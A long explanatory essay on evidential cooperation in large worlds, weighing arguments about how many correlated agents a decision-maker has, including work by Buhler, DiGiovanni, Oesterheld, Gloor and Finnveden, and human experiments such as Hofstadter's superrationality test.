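A simple model, which isn't Buhler's, makes this clearer. In it, each agent's choice has one of three sources. With probability s, it depends on considerations that are the same for everyone, such as whether the argument for ECL is sound. With probability v, it depends on considerations specific to her values, such as whether there are still ways to promote them with few resources. Otherwise, it depends on accidents such as her mood. Each source is a fair coin toss between cooperating and defecting. Everyone shares the first toss, agents with the same values share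 the second, and each agent has her own third toss.

Two agents' choices are then correlated only if they depend on the same toss. For agents with different values, d is s². For agents with the same values, it is s² + v². If there are two very large groups of equal size, b_other must exceed 1 + (v/s)² times b_u:

| Common to all (s) | Specific to values (v) | Accidents | d, same values | d, different values | b_other must exceed |
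|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.25 b_u |
| 6% | 3% | 91% | 0.0045 | 0.0036 | 1.25 b_u |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 5 b_u |
| 9% | 90% | 1% | 0.82 | 0.0081 | 101 b_u |

In the second row, accidents determine most choices, and every correlation is a hundred times weaker than in the first row, but the threshold is the same. In the last row, accidents hardly matter and the threshold is very high.

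Buhler's argument partly holds if some agents are near-copies of Alice, in almost exactly the same state and surroundings. A near-copy shares even her accidental features, so its d stays close to 1 however fragile correlation is for everyone else. Suppose one in a hundred of the agents who share Alice's values is a near-copy. The threshold then rises only from 1.25 to about 1.27 in the first row, but from 1.25 to about 4 in the second. So fragility favours like-minded agents if there are enough near-copies, which is most plausible if the many-worlds interpretation is true.

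Buhler also suggests in a footnote that the gains from trade might be fairly large even if agents with different values were a tiny fraction of the set, provided that the set was enormous. This can be right if returns diminish, but it is wrong if b_u and b_other are fixed, because increasing the number of agents then doesn't change the ratio. In Treutlein's square-root model, some compromise always benefits both sides, and the total gain grows with the number of agents. But if agents who share your values outweigh the others by 100 to 1, you should give the others' values only about one ten-thousandth of your resources, so the total gain could be enormous even though your own behaviour hardly changed.

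### Partners whose values you cannot predict

Buhler's other argument concerns correlated agents who don't share Alice's values, such as one he calls Alix. To be correlated with Alice, Alix must have followed one of a few narrow paths to a very similar way of thinking. It would be surprising if superrational agents were equally likely to follow those paths whatever their values. So even the correlated agents with different values are probably an unrepresentative sample, and Alice doesn't know in what way, or what share of all correlated agents they make up.

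Buhler thinks that to find out, she would need simulations accurate enough to track how tiny differences change people's beliefs. These would take a lot of resources, and she could infer little about anyone else's correlated agents from what she learned about her own. If she relied on rough guesses instead, he thinks she would be more likely to sacrifice something for nothing than to gain from trade. He concludes that she should assume ECL makes no difference to her plans until she has solid evidence that it does. He quotes similar doubts from Gloor and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suspects any such efforts made with our present understanding will look very misguided in hindsight.

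But if Alice has no idea whether her correlated agents are more or less likely than other superrational agents to value art, the general figure may still be her best estimate. Buhler would probably no longer accept this reply, because he has since become more sceptical of acting on best guesses that seem arbitrary. That scepticism also applies to many other plans for improving the distant future, though, perhaps including Alice's original plan.

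*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* makes a similar point about cluelessness, the worry that we can't tell whether the overall effects of our actions are good or bad. If the world is large and our choices are correlated with those of strange and distant agents, we have unpredictable acausal effects whether or not we practise ECL, so Alice can't avoid the problem by ignoring ECL. She could bet that she has no acausal effects, on the grounds that otherwise she wouldn't know what to do, but Nguyen and Aldred suspect that this principle would commit her to many other uncomfortable bets. These replies weaken the presumption in favour of her original plan, but they don't give her a reason to prefer any particular compromise or meet Buhler's demand for evidence about the other agents' values.

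### DiGiovanni's argument about shared values

Buhler now regards his essay as superseded by DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), which he thinks makes the same case better. The Center on Long-Term Risk dates DiGiovanni's essay to 26 December 2025, but it had circulated earlier, and Buhler cites it as written in 2023 and published in 2024.

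DiGiovanni is sceptical that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. He also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. This claim concerns the values of the correlated agents, so it could be true even if the set of them were enormous.

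For the difference in correlation to make ECL irrelevant to your choice, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. ECL recommends a compromise among the values of the agents correlated with you, and gives more weight to those who are more strongly correlated.
2. Agents are much more correlated with those who share their values.
3. The difference is large enough to outweigh the gains from helping agents with other values.

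If all three premises are true, the compromise will be close to what you would have done anyway. Supporters of ECL can accept the first premise, so the argument depends mostly on the second. But the second isn't sufficient without the third, because a large enough b_other can make up for weaker correlation.

A supporter of ECL might also reply that most agents in a large world don't share your values, so their numbers could make up for their weaker correlation. This depends on whether one act can serve many value systems at once. If it can, being in a small minority makes cooperating more attractive, because you benefit from the help of a much larger group. But if there are many value systems of equal size and each act helps only one of the others, picked at random, the number of systems cancels out and the threshold is again the ratio of the two correlations.

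In the three-source model above, the second premise is true if v is much larger than s. It might be, because whether you should join a compromise depends on what your values would gain, what they would lose and how many other agents already serve them. Agents therefore face much the same calculation as you if they share your values and a different one if they don't. But all of these calculations have the same form. If nearly everyone stands to gain a lot, small differences in the figures won't change anyone's answer, which will depend mainly on whether the general argument for ECL is sound.

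The larger the gains from trade, the larger v must be for cooperation to fail. If b_other is three times b_u, cooperation fails once v is more than about 1.4 times s. If b_other is a hundred times b_u, v must be about ten times s. DiGiovanni has since written that his sceptical argument "basically holds up", although he considers other topics more important. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that agents all face the same abstract choice, whether to commit to cooperating. This is in effect an attempt to find a decision for which v is small.

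## The view that the set has no fixed boundary

There may be several ways to describe your decision, and each description can suggest a different set of correlated agents. The arguments so far, for both large and small sets, mostly rely on the assumption that you know what you are deciding.

Suppose the case for ECL persuades you to spend some of your money on things that only distant agents value. You can truthfully describe this act in three ways, and each gives you a different set of counterparts. If you describe it as sending C in a donation game across the multiverse, your counterparts are the agents who see themselves as playing such a game. If you describe it as helping distant value systems, they also include agents who do so out of kindness and have never heard of ECL. If you describe it as following the policy you would want all reasoners to follow, they include agents whose policy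 requires something quite unlike what you did.

### Acts, reasons and maxims

In Oesterheld's example of the two injured friends, Anna bandages her right arm with her left hand, and Bob later hurts his left arm. Several true descriptions of what Anna did lead to absurd predictions about Bob:

| Description of what Anna did | Prediction about Bob |
|---|---|
| Bandaged a right arm | He bandages his uninjured arm |
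| Used her left hand | He bandages with his injured arm |
| Bandaged Anna | He bandages Anna |
| Stopped her own bleeding | He bandages his left arm with his right hand |

Only the last description includes her reason. Anna knows this reason by introspection, so her act doesn't lead her to expect that people everywhere are about to bandage things. Oesterheld's rule is that acting for a reason gives you no evidence about agents indifferent to that reason. Under this rule, the kind strangers are not in your set if you acted because of the argument for ECL.

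But reasons can also be described in more than one way. Yours could be Oesterheld's argument in his own words, the idea that similar reasoners decide alike, or the hope of gaining from trade. Hardly any aliens will have encountered his exact words, while the hope of gaining from trade would link you to anyone in the universe who trades. You can narrow down these descriptions by asking what would have changed your mind. If a differently worded argument would have persuaded you just as well, the wording wasn't part of your reason. The correlation was part of it if you would have kept your money after learning that no one else was correlated with you. However, few people know precisely what would have changed their minds, so this test may not settle on one description.

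Oesterheld compares the problem to one in Kant's ethics. Kant's categorical imperative tells you to act only on a maxim that you could will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle behind an act, and any act fits many maxims. Oesterheld says nobody seems to know precisely how to pick the right one, which makes the imperative hard to apply. He thinks there may be no single right maxim, but he is more optimistic about correlations. They would follow from solutions to decision theory and to "naturalized induction", the problem of how an agent that is part of the world should form beliefs about it. Such solutions probably depend on prior beliefs, but he thinks it makes more sense to speak of a correct solution here than in Kant's case.

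Another difference helps Oesterheld. Kant's test concerns an imaginary world in which everyone follows your maxim, whereas EDT requires only the probability of what others will actually do, given what you do. So a follower of EDT doesn't have to find the one true description of her act. She can treat each description as a hypothesis about which parts of her reasoning a stranger shares, and divide her credence among them to get a value for d.

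### Whether similarity has a correct value

The opposing view is that these credences may have no correct values, even for agents who know everything relevant about each other. The argument for it starts with two computer programs, Alice and Bob, who play a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each is too complicated for the other to predict fully. But Alice notices that their code has a similar logical structure, or that the same training method produced them both, and concludes that they will probably make the same choice.

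This is a belief about mathematics, because the code already determines what each program will do. When Alice compares what Bob does if she cooperates with what he does if she defects, one of the two cases is mathematically impossible, though she doesn't yet know which.

Many questions about what would have happened can in principle be answered by calculation. For example, you could use the laws of physics to work out what would have followed if a quantum coin had landed the other way. But no calculation could settle whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true if some digit of π were a 9 when it isn't, because a false mathematical statement implies everything. Your answer depends on which other mathematical facts you hold fixed. Someone who has seen a proof that a 9 would make the theorem false will say it would be false, while someone who hasn't might give it a 50% chance of being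 true. According to this argument, no choice of facts to hold fixed is privileged, so no estimate of how similar Alice and Bob are is privileged either.

To see why this matters, suppose each player can either keep $1 or give the other $3, so that giving is worthwhile if d exceeds one third. (The payoffs and estimates here are only illustrative.) Alice holds one collection of facts fixed and arrives at a d of 0.6, while Bob holds another fixed and arrives at 0.2:

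| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of d | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Expected return from giving | $1.80 | $0.60 |
| Choice | Gives | Keeps |
| Payoff | $0 | $4 |

Alice loses a dollar by cooperating, but this doesn't refute her estimate, since she never thought a match was certain. The outcome doesn't refute Bob's estimate either, because he will never find out what Alice would have done if he had given. If both had estimated 0.6, each would have received $3.

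If Alice knew Bob's estimate, she could work out that he would keep his dollar. Her own choice would then give her almost no further evidence about his, and she would keep hers too. So when both estimates are known, the more sceptical player can prevent cooperation. Alice doesn't know the estimates of agents in distant worlds, so when she sets d she has to allow for the chance that theirs are lower than hers.

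Experience may not bring the two programs' estimates together. Mathematicians improve their guesses by checking them against proofs, but a guess about what Bob does if Alice cooperates can be checked only if she cooperates. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment to encourage Bob to cooperate. Her rules of thumb suggest that he would react badly, so she drops the idea. Bob's own rules of thumb would have led him to reciprocate. They miss the chance to cooperate, and because neither learns of the mistake, it can happen again.

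Talking doesn't necessarily help either. If Alice announces that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut", he still has to judge what he can infer from it about how her code would respond to the word. The programs could test their estimates by occasionally cooperating at random. But random choices can lead to worse outcomes and disrupt cooperation that already works, and agents in distant worlds could never observe the results.

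This problem is less serious if capable reasoners converge on the same methods. Predicting ordinary mathematics well may require methods that also settle most questions about correlation. Nearly any good reasoner will expect a near-copy of herself to do what she does. It is less clear that good reasoners will agree about strangers, partly because the number of questions about what one agent will do if another makes a given choice may grow much faster than the number of answers anyone can check. Even so, one proponent of the argument thinks there is only about a 20% chance that this problem would stop superintelligences from coordinating, assuming they want to and face no other obstacles.

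This view is closer to Oesterheld's than it first appears, since he accepts that the answer probably depends on prior beliefs. If rationality requires particular priors, at least one of Alice and Bob has made a mistake. If it doesn't, both estimates may be correct given their priors. This is compatible with EDT, which already defines your set by your own credences. But ECL also requires your partners to act, and they will act on their own credences.

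### Dividing cakes without talking

Even agents who agree about how similar they are may not know which of their actions correspond. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players with strongly correlated ways of deciding own strawberry and vanilla cakes. They know one another's tastes and can send one another any amount of cake, but they can't communicate. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. Counting a cake of the less preferred flavour as 1, we can compare what they start with to two possible redistributions:

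| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (3) | 3 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry (1) |
| Oesterheld's redistribution | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (5) | 1 strawberry (4) | 2 vanilla (2) |
| Another redistribution | 2 vanilla (4) | 2 strawberry (8) | 2 vanilla (2) |

Both redistributions make everyone better off, as would infinitely many others. Suppose player 1 sends her strawberry cake to player 2. Player 2 has no strawberry cake to send back, so her corresponding act might be to send one vanilla cake, half of her cakes, or enough to give player 1 an equal gain. Oesterheld concludes that it is unclear what the players' decisions correlate with.

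Oesterheld's solution is to have the players choose a shared goal, a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and then each do their part in achieving it. Adopting a goal depends less on what you own, so it should be better evidence about what the others will do. But this works only if you adopt the goal for reasons the others share. Oesterheld points out that if you accept a sum of rescaled utilities because you already know it favours you, you learn little about whether the players it harms will accept it.

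### Gloor's cooperation heuristics

Few people could calculate such a sum for the whole multiverse. Lukas Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, therefore proposes "cooperation heuristics", simple rules that approximate the ideal compromise. One is to greatly advance the values of other superrational agents when you can do so with little sacrifice, and to avoid harming those values for a small gain.

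Gloor lists many ways in which agents who practise ECL may differ. Their values may be common or rare, and some values are much easier to serve than others. Agents also differ in their expertise, how much they know about one another, and how much ECL would require them to change their plans. These differences could break the correlation between their decisions. For example, an agent who would have to give up her life's work has a reason to reject ECL that doesn't apply to an agent who can carry on as before.

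Gloor answers that whether two agents' situations are similar depends on how abstractly they think about their decision. All agents have a reason to look for the general rule that would bring the largest gains if everyone followed it. They might all follow the same rule and still do very different things. For instance, agents with four different value systems might all work on a priority that those values share, while agents with four other value systems work on another. Each agent directly helps only some of the others, but all follow the rule of looking for shared priorities.

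A rule can also limit whom you help without breaking the correlation. If you cooperate mainly with the value systems you know best, civilisations with completely alien values will probably do the same among themselves. This sounds reasonable and efficient to Gloor.

He warns of "superrationalizing", in which the rule you think you are following differs from the one that actually guides you. He imagines Straightforwardists, who want much the same things as most participants, and Complicatedists, who don't care for the usual priorities. A Straightforwardist may decide that rough guesses about the compromise are good enough, and expect everyone else to guess roughly too. But she accepts rough guesses because they happen to favour her values. A Complicatedist has no such reason, so the Straightforwardist's choice is poor evidence that the Complicatedist will do the same.

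The Complicatedist can make a similar mistake. She may work on a popular priority that doesn't further her values, trusting that agents better placed to help her will be just as diligent. But if she chose the priority carelessly, her choice is evidence only that other agents may be choosing carelessly too, in which case nobody may help her. To avoid both mistakes, agents would need to follow a rule that benefits both value systems fairly, which Gloor accepts may be extremely complicated in practice.

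### Finnveden's procedure for unequal situations

A heuristic of this kind doesn't determine how much each agent should give. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, sets out an ideal procedure for working this out, which real agents could only approximate. It treats "decide by following this procedure" as an action in its own right, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Consider every agent who is trying to decide what to do, and draw up a joint policy that assigns an action to each of them.
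2. Check that you expect your values to do better if you follow the procedure than if you simply promote them. This requires an estimate of how much more likely the others are to follow it if you do.
3. Make the same check for every other agent, using her own estimates of her influence on you and on the rest.
4. Among the policies that pass, look for one that leaves no mutual gains unclaimed, divides the gains fairly, and is either a natural choice for everyone or robust to small differences in what agents choose.

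Since the case for following the procedure doesn't mention anyone's particular situation, Finnveden thinks your choice to follow it is plausibly quite analogous to other agents' choices to do so.

In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks the other is 50 percentage points more likely to follow the procedure if they follow it themselves. Alice expects to gain if half of Bob's transfer is more than $1, so he must send more than $2. Bob expects to gain if half of Alice's $5 is more than he sends, so he must send less than $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents.

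When at least one side can adjust how much it gives, a mutually beneficial deal exists if

c_AB × c_BA × (g_B / l_A) × (g_A / l_B) > 1,

where c_AB is the influence Alice thinks she has over Bob, c_BA is the influence he thinks he has over her, g_A and g_B are what each gains from the other's help, and l_A and l_B are what each loses by helping. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. If both estimates were 0.4, it would be 0.8 and no deal would be possible.

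The two estimates don't need to match. If Alice's were 0.9 and Bob's were 0.3, the product would be 1.35, and any transfer between about $1.11 and $1.50 would satisfy both agents. So agents who disagree about how similar they are can sometimes still cooperate, if they can adjust their terms. But they would have to know each other's estimates to find those terms, which Finnveden explicitly assumes they do.

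He applies the same approach to very large groups. Alice wants paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob wants staples and can make either item for $6. By giving up one paperclip, Alice can make six staples, but each thinks their influence over the other is only 0.1. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, far too low for a deal between just the two of them.

Now suppose there are huge numbers of agents like each of them, and each agent has an influence of 0.2 over any other with the same values. Nearly all of the cost of cooperating now comes from these like-minded agents, so the two estimates of influence over the other group have to be divided by the two estimates of influence within a group:

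(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5.

A deal is now possible. If the groups are equally large, for every paperclip that agents like Alice give up to make six staples, agents like Bob must make between two and three paperclips. The sizes of the groups cancel out of the formula because the terms of the deal can compensate for a difference in size.

Finnveden also describes a game in which his procedure goes wrong. Agents i and j can each press a button that costs the presser $1, takes $1 from k and gives $3 to the other member of the pair. If i and j both press, each gains $2 and k loses $2. Agent k also has a button, which costs her $1 and gives $1 each to i and j. If all three press, i and j gain $3 each and k loses $3, so the three together gain only $3. No transfers among them can leave i and j with at least $2 each and k without a loss, because that would take at least $4.

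The procedure calls for a deal that benefits all three, but i and j do better by cooperating with each other and excluding k. Agent i can reason that if she follows this narrower plan, j probably will too, and she needs only j. She is choosing between two kinds of cooperation, which the procedure does not account for. Agent k is worse off if "cooperate with agents like j" is as natural a description as "cooperate with everyone".

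### One commitment for everyone

Nguyen and Aldred avoid most of these calculations by suggesting that all agents face the same abstract choice. In *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, they specify the choice as a commitment to do your best, from now on, to benefit the combined values of the agents with whom you practise ECL. They are optimistic that many different agents will find this commitment natural and be able to make it, and that agents are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it. If so, it doesn't matter that the agents' concrete options have little in common.

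Nguyen and Aldred accept that the differences in options are a challenge, and they know of unpublished arguments that these differences make ECL irrelevant. In their example, another agent can pay $1 to give you $10, and you can transfer any amount to her. You must guess how much to send, and the two of you may also disagree about what counts as doing nothing. If she can also give you $1 at no cost to herself, you might regard that as the minimum, while she regards it as a favour. They think such problems reduce the expected value of ECL without making it irrelevant.

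A commenter on their answers called the optimism about this commitment "a huge crux" for how common and relevant ECL is. The commenter found the claim plausible enough to count somewhat in ECL's favour but remained unconvinced, because intending to do something isn't the same as making your future self do it. Suppose you make the commitment today, and next year you face an act that is good for many other values but much worse for your own. If you go ahead, your act is evidence about agents who decide as you do in that concrete situation. It may not be evidence about agents making the abstract commitment, because by then you know that you didn't reach your decision by simply maximising everyone's combined values. This knowledge may screen off the earlier commitment, much as noticing a craving screens off the gene in the chewing gum problem.

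You could try to bind yourself, for example by spending time among people with other values until you shared them. The commenter was wary of changing irreversibly because of an argument with so many doubtful steps. An ideal agent could promise to return to her old values if she found a mistake in the argument, but people can't do this. Such methods might also fall far short of the full commitment. And the more specific your method, the fewer agents are choosing anything similar, which would again shrink the correlation that the abstract commitment was meant to provide.

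One answer is that updateless agents don't need to bind themselves. Oesterheld describes two agents who will each receive two buttons for a distant cake machine. One button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20% more cake to the other agent. Each can press only one. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, but they don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. If both flavours are equally likely, and one unit of the less preferred flavour is worth 1, their options compare as follows:

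| Shared policy | Expected value to each agent beforehand | Agent 1, if the cake is vanilla | Agent 2, if the cake is vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your cake | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Send your cake to the other agent | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Give all cake to whoever likes it more | 2.2 | 0 | 4.4 |

Before they know the flavour, both agents are in the same position and prefer the last policy. Once they learn that the cake is vanilla, agent 1 has to give everything away, while agent 2 only has to keep what she has. An updateless agent 1 still follows the policy, but a person who merely intended to follow it might not, so this answers the commenter's worry only for agents who are actually updateless.

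Nguyen and Aldred also suggest leaving the details to the future. They think people should work on getting powerful AI systems to practise ECL and otherwise favour actions that are cooperative towards many different values. An AI system might be able to keep commitments that people can't, but someone still has to decide how seriously to pursue this. Nguyen and Aldred note that, under EDT, a superficial attempt by us is evidence that civilisations like ours are making superficial attempts too.

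### Whether abstraction adds correlation

Deciding in a more abstract way can change d, but merely describing your decision more abstractly can't, because the description doesn't change what you know or do. Any extra correlation you gain is useful only if it leads other agents to do something you value.

A simple model, which doesn't come from these authors, separates the two steps. Let d measure how much your adopting a policy raises the probability that another agent adopts it. Suppose she helps your values with probability f if she adopts the policy and with probability g if she doesn't, and that your choice tells you nothing more about what she does. Your adopting the policy then raises the probability that she helps you by

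d × (f − g).

A more abstract policy will usually have a higher d, because more agents are deciding whether to adopt it. But f − g will usually be lower, because the policy determines less of what they do. With figures chosen for illustration:

| What you decide | d | f − g | Increase in the probability of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out one detailed plan for helping others' values | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
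| Help others' values whenever it is cheap | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Try to be a good agent | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

With these figures, the best policy is general enough for strangers to consider it and specific enough to affect what they do. If f − g fell as fast as d rose, making the policy more general would add nothing.

You can't get the benefit of a more general policy by giving your act a more general name. If you choose a plan because it suits you and then call it cooperation, your choice is evidence about agents who do what suits them. To get the benefit, you have to settle the general question first and act on your answer, even when it turns out badly for you. Gloor's Straightforwardist doesn't do this, and neither does anyone who accepts a method of adding up utilities because she knows it favours her.

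In this model, the objection from shared values might reappear after agents have adopted a policy. DiGiovanni thinks agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. This could be true of the decision to keep to an abstract policy even if it is false of the decision to adopt it. Agents with all kinds of values might adopt the policy for the same reason, and then each would learn what it required her to give up. Those with your values would tend to face the same sacrifices as you, so your keeping to the policy might be evidence mainly that they will keep to it too.

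## How alike human decision-makers are

Experiments and surveys give some evidence of how alike human decision-makers are. People differ in at least three ways that matter for acausal cooperation, and these differences do not all affect the number of partners in the same way.

Differences in reasoning lower correlation. If you cooperate because you compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, while your neighbour always picks the dominant option, you can infer little about her choice from yours. Differences in situation make it unclear which choices correspond. A surgeon and a farmer might reason identically about helping strangers but never face matching options. Differences in values create the gains from trade, so a population without them would contain no partners.

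Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 20% reason about a decision as you do, 50% face a recognisably similar choice, and 30% have different values from yours. If these traits are independent, 30 people have all three and are possible partners. There will be fewer if people who reason like you mostly share your values, as Buhler and DiGiovanni suspect.

Laboratory games mostly test the first kind of difference. Every player faces the same choice, and the experimenter pays each one separately, so their interests differ by design. If players choose differently, they must differ in how they think or in what they care about besides the money.

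### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In 1983, Hofstadter tested superrationality on twenty friends, as he describes in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). The payoffs were harsher than in Oesterheld's simplified donation game. Each friend's answer counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. In every pairing, both friends earned $3 if they cooperated and $1 if they defected. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told them to maximise their own winnings and not to consult anyone.

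Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while six cooperated and received $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating. He concluded that he couldn't affect what anyone else did, so he might as well treat their answers as fixed. The cooperators weren't following Hofstadter's argument either. Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin.

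Scott Buresh came closest to superrationality. He assumed that the others were going through the same mental process, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and inferred that about a third of them would cooperate. He then treated that number as fixed and defected. So he used his wavering as evidence about what the others would do, but didn't use his final decision that way.

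The result is fairly good evidence that clever people don't arrive at superrationality unprompted. It is weaker evidence about how correlated their decisions are, since people who defect because defection is dominant may be deciding in strongly correlated ways. Hofstadter later wished that his letter had stressed the players' rationality more.

The payoffs also favored cooperating only if the players were very similar. If another player matches your choice with probability p whatever you do, cooperating earns 3p from her on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better only if p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Two friends picked at random from the twenty would have given the same answer only 56% of the time. Adding players doesn't lower this threshold, because defecting earns more against each opponent separately, whereas in the simplified game it earns a single $5. A follower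 of EDT could reasonably have defected too, unless she thought the others were very like her.

Similarity can also spread doubt. Bob Wolf, a mathematician who argued for defecting, invented a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation, while Wolf would push even if the others were all logicians. If the others decide independently, refraining pays more on average only when each of them is at least 88.6% likely to refrain.

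Hofstadter noticed that if you waver slightly, you should suspect that everyone else is wavering too. That gives you more reason to push, and you should suspect that the others have noticed this as well. He calls this "reverberant doubt". Players who were certain they were exact copies would avoid it by comparing $1,000 with $100, but players who are merely similar might all talk themselves into pushing.

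### Cooperating only when you don't know

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, report a pattern that looks more favourable to acausal reasoning. In some rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, participants learned what the other player had done before they chose. In others, they learned nothing. Oesterheld quotes these rates of defection:

| What the participant knew | Defected | Cooperated |
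|---|---|---|
| The other player defected | 97% | 3% |
| The other player cooperated | 84% | 16% |
| Nothing | 63% | 37% |

According to the sure-thing principle, someone who would defect after learning the other player's choice, whatever it was, should also defect without knowing it. A follower of EDT can have a good reason to break this rule, because her own choice stops being evidence about the other player's choice once she learns it. Oesterheld adds that reputation and altruism can't explain why people cooperate more when they don't know the other player's choice, since both should make people most cooperative after learning that the other player had cooperated.

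The people who cooperate in one condition may not be those who cooperate in another. *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* (Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, 2024) shows that group averages can still reveal that some people violate the sure-thing principle. At most 3% + 16% = 19% of people would cooperate after at least one of the two announcements. If everyone followed the sure-thing principle, only those people could cooperate when told nothing. But 37% did, so if the figures hold for the whole population, at least 18% must cooperate only when told nothing.

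Their rule can also show that a result proves less than it seems to. In a gambling experiment by Tversky and Shafir, 69% of one group would repeat a bet after winning it, 57% of another would repeat it after losing, and only 38% of a third would repeat it without knowing the result. Under the rule, any figure of 26% or more is compatible with everyone following the principle, so the 38% does not prove the same effect, though it looks similar.

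In a second version of the gambling experiment, the same people answered all three questions, and 30 of the 98 participants violated the principle. Most of these would have repeated the bet after a win and after a loss, but not before learning the result. This counts against an acausal reading of the prisoner's dilemma figures, because nobody thinks that accepting a second bet is evidence about how the first one turned out. Shafir and Tversky explain both results, and choices in Newcomb's problem, by arguing that people who face uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn. Some of the 18% may have been reasoning from correlation, but the experiment can't separate them from people who hadn't worked out what they would do in each case.

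### Projecting your own choice onto others

A more direct test is to ask people how similar they expect the other player to be. According to Oesterheld, Fischer (2009) found that participants who cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tended to give a higher probability that their opponent would choose as they did. *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* describes a later experiment with three one-shot games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Participants formed an impression of similarity after only a short encounter with a stranger, and this impression together with the payoffs accounted for their choices.

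Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone (2012), in *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas*, defend this kind of reasoning as rational. They hypothesize that people cooperate to the extent that they believe others respond to the situation as they do. They tested this against rival explanations in three studies with a modified prisoner's dilemma and concluded that only their hypothesis fitted the data. Toma and Woltin, in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, agree that cooperation needs explaining, since many people cooperate even though defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

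In a note, Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone distinguish two correlations. When pairs of players are compared after the game, their choices are uncorrelated because they acted independently. But before the game, a player can still expect others to be more likely to cooperate if she does. This expectation follows from not knowing how many people cooperate, though it may look like an illusion.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate, although the calculation isn't theirs. Let μ be the share of people you expect to cooperate and σ the standard deviation of your uncertainty about that share. If you regard yourself as a random member of the population, then

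d = σ² / (μ(1 − μ)).

Suppose you start out thinking that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and then learn how n other people chose. On average, d falls as follows:

| Other people's choices you have seen | d |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 7 | about 0.1 |
| 97 | about 0.01 |
| 997 | about 0.001 |

A player who knows nothing about how people behave should therefore think there is a 67% chance that a stranger will match her choice, just short of the 71% required in Hofstadter's game. Most people know much more about other humans, so they should infer much less about a stranger's choice from their own.

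After seven of his telephone calls, Hofstadter had five defectors and two cooperators. He asked whether it would be reasonable to extrapolate to fourteen and six, which was the final result. Television networks extrapolate in the same way when they predict elections from early returns, and he notes that two counties on opposite sides of the country can vote alike for decades without influencing each other. He offers this as support for superrationality. But it also counts against it, because a player who had heard those seven answers could expect her own cooperation to mean only about 1.2 more cooperators among the other twelve players still to answer.

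People seem to have a good idea of how others will behave. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. As this payoff rose, cooperation rose from 23% to 60%, and participants' beliefs about the rates were close to the truth. If people can already predict others this well, their own choices give them less new evidence about what others will do. However, average beliefs could be accurate even if cooperators guessed too high and defectors too low. The rise in cooperation fits the similarity hypothesis, because when the reward for mutual cooperation is larger, players need a lower probability of matching to make cooperation worthwhile. It also fits the simpler explanation that people like to increase the total payoff.

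Projection may also be a habit that has little to do with deciding well. In a volunteer's dilemma, one person has to make a sacrifice for everyone to benefit. Ideally, you volunteer when you expect the other person not to, so volunteering should be negatively correlated with expecting the other person to volunteer. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) found that its more than 1,000 participants still tended to project their own choice onto the other player. So a cooperator who expects cooperation may have decided first, for reasons such as a social norm, and formed the expectation afterwards.

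Oesterheld lists other explanations for cooperation. In one experiment, participants' choices varied with whether they saw a video image of another participant, a subtle cue that their reputation might be at stake. Yudkowsky suggests that people can't really pretend to be selfish, so they count the other player's reward even when instructed not to.

Behaviour can in principle distinguish these motives. Daley and Sadowski (2016) prove in *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"* that their model, in which players act as though their choice influenced the other player's, is logically distinct from standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity in prisoner's dilemmas. But players could fit this model even if they are wrong about how alike they are.

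### Whether correlation matters among people on Earth

Even if people's decisions are somewhat correlated, the ordinary effects of their actions could matter much more. Leslie and Soares think acausal reasoning is relevant to everyday dealings between people. Gary Drescher, in his 2006 book *Good and Real*, argues that it gives even egoists a reason to behave altruistically. Paul Almond, Arif Ahmed and Oesterheld think acausal reasoning is rarely relevant on Earth.

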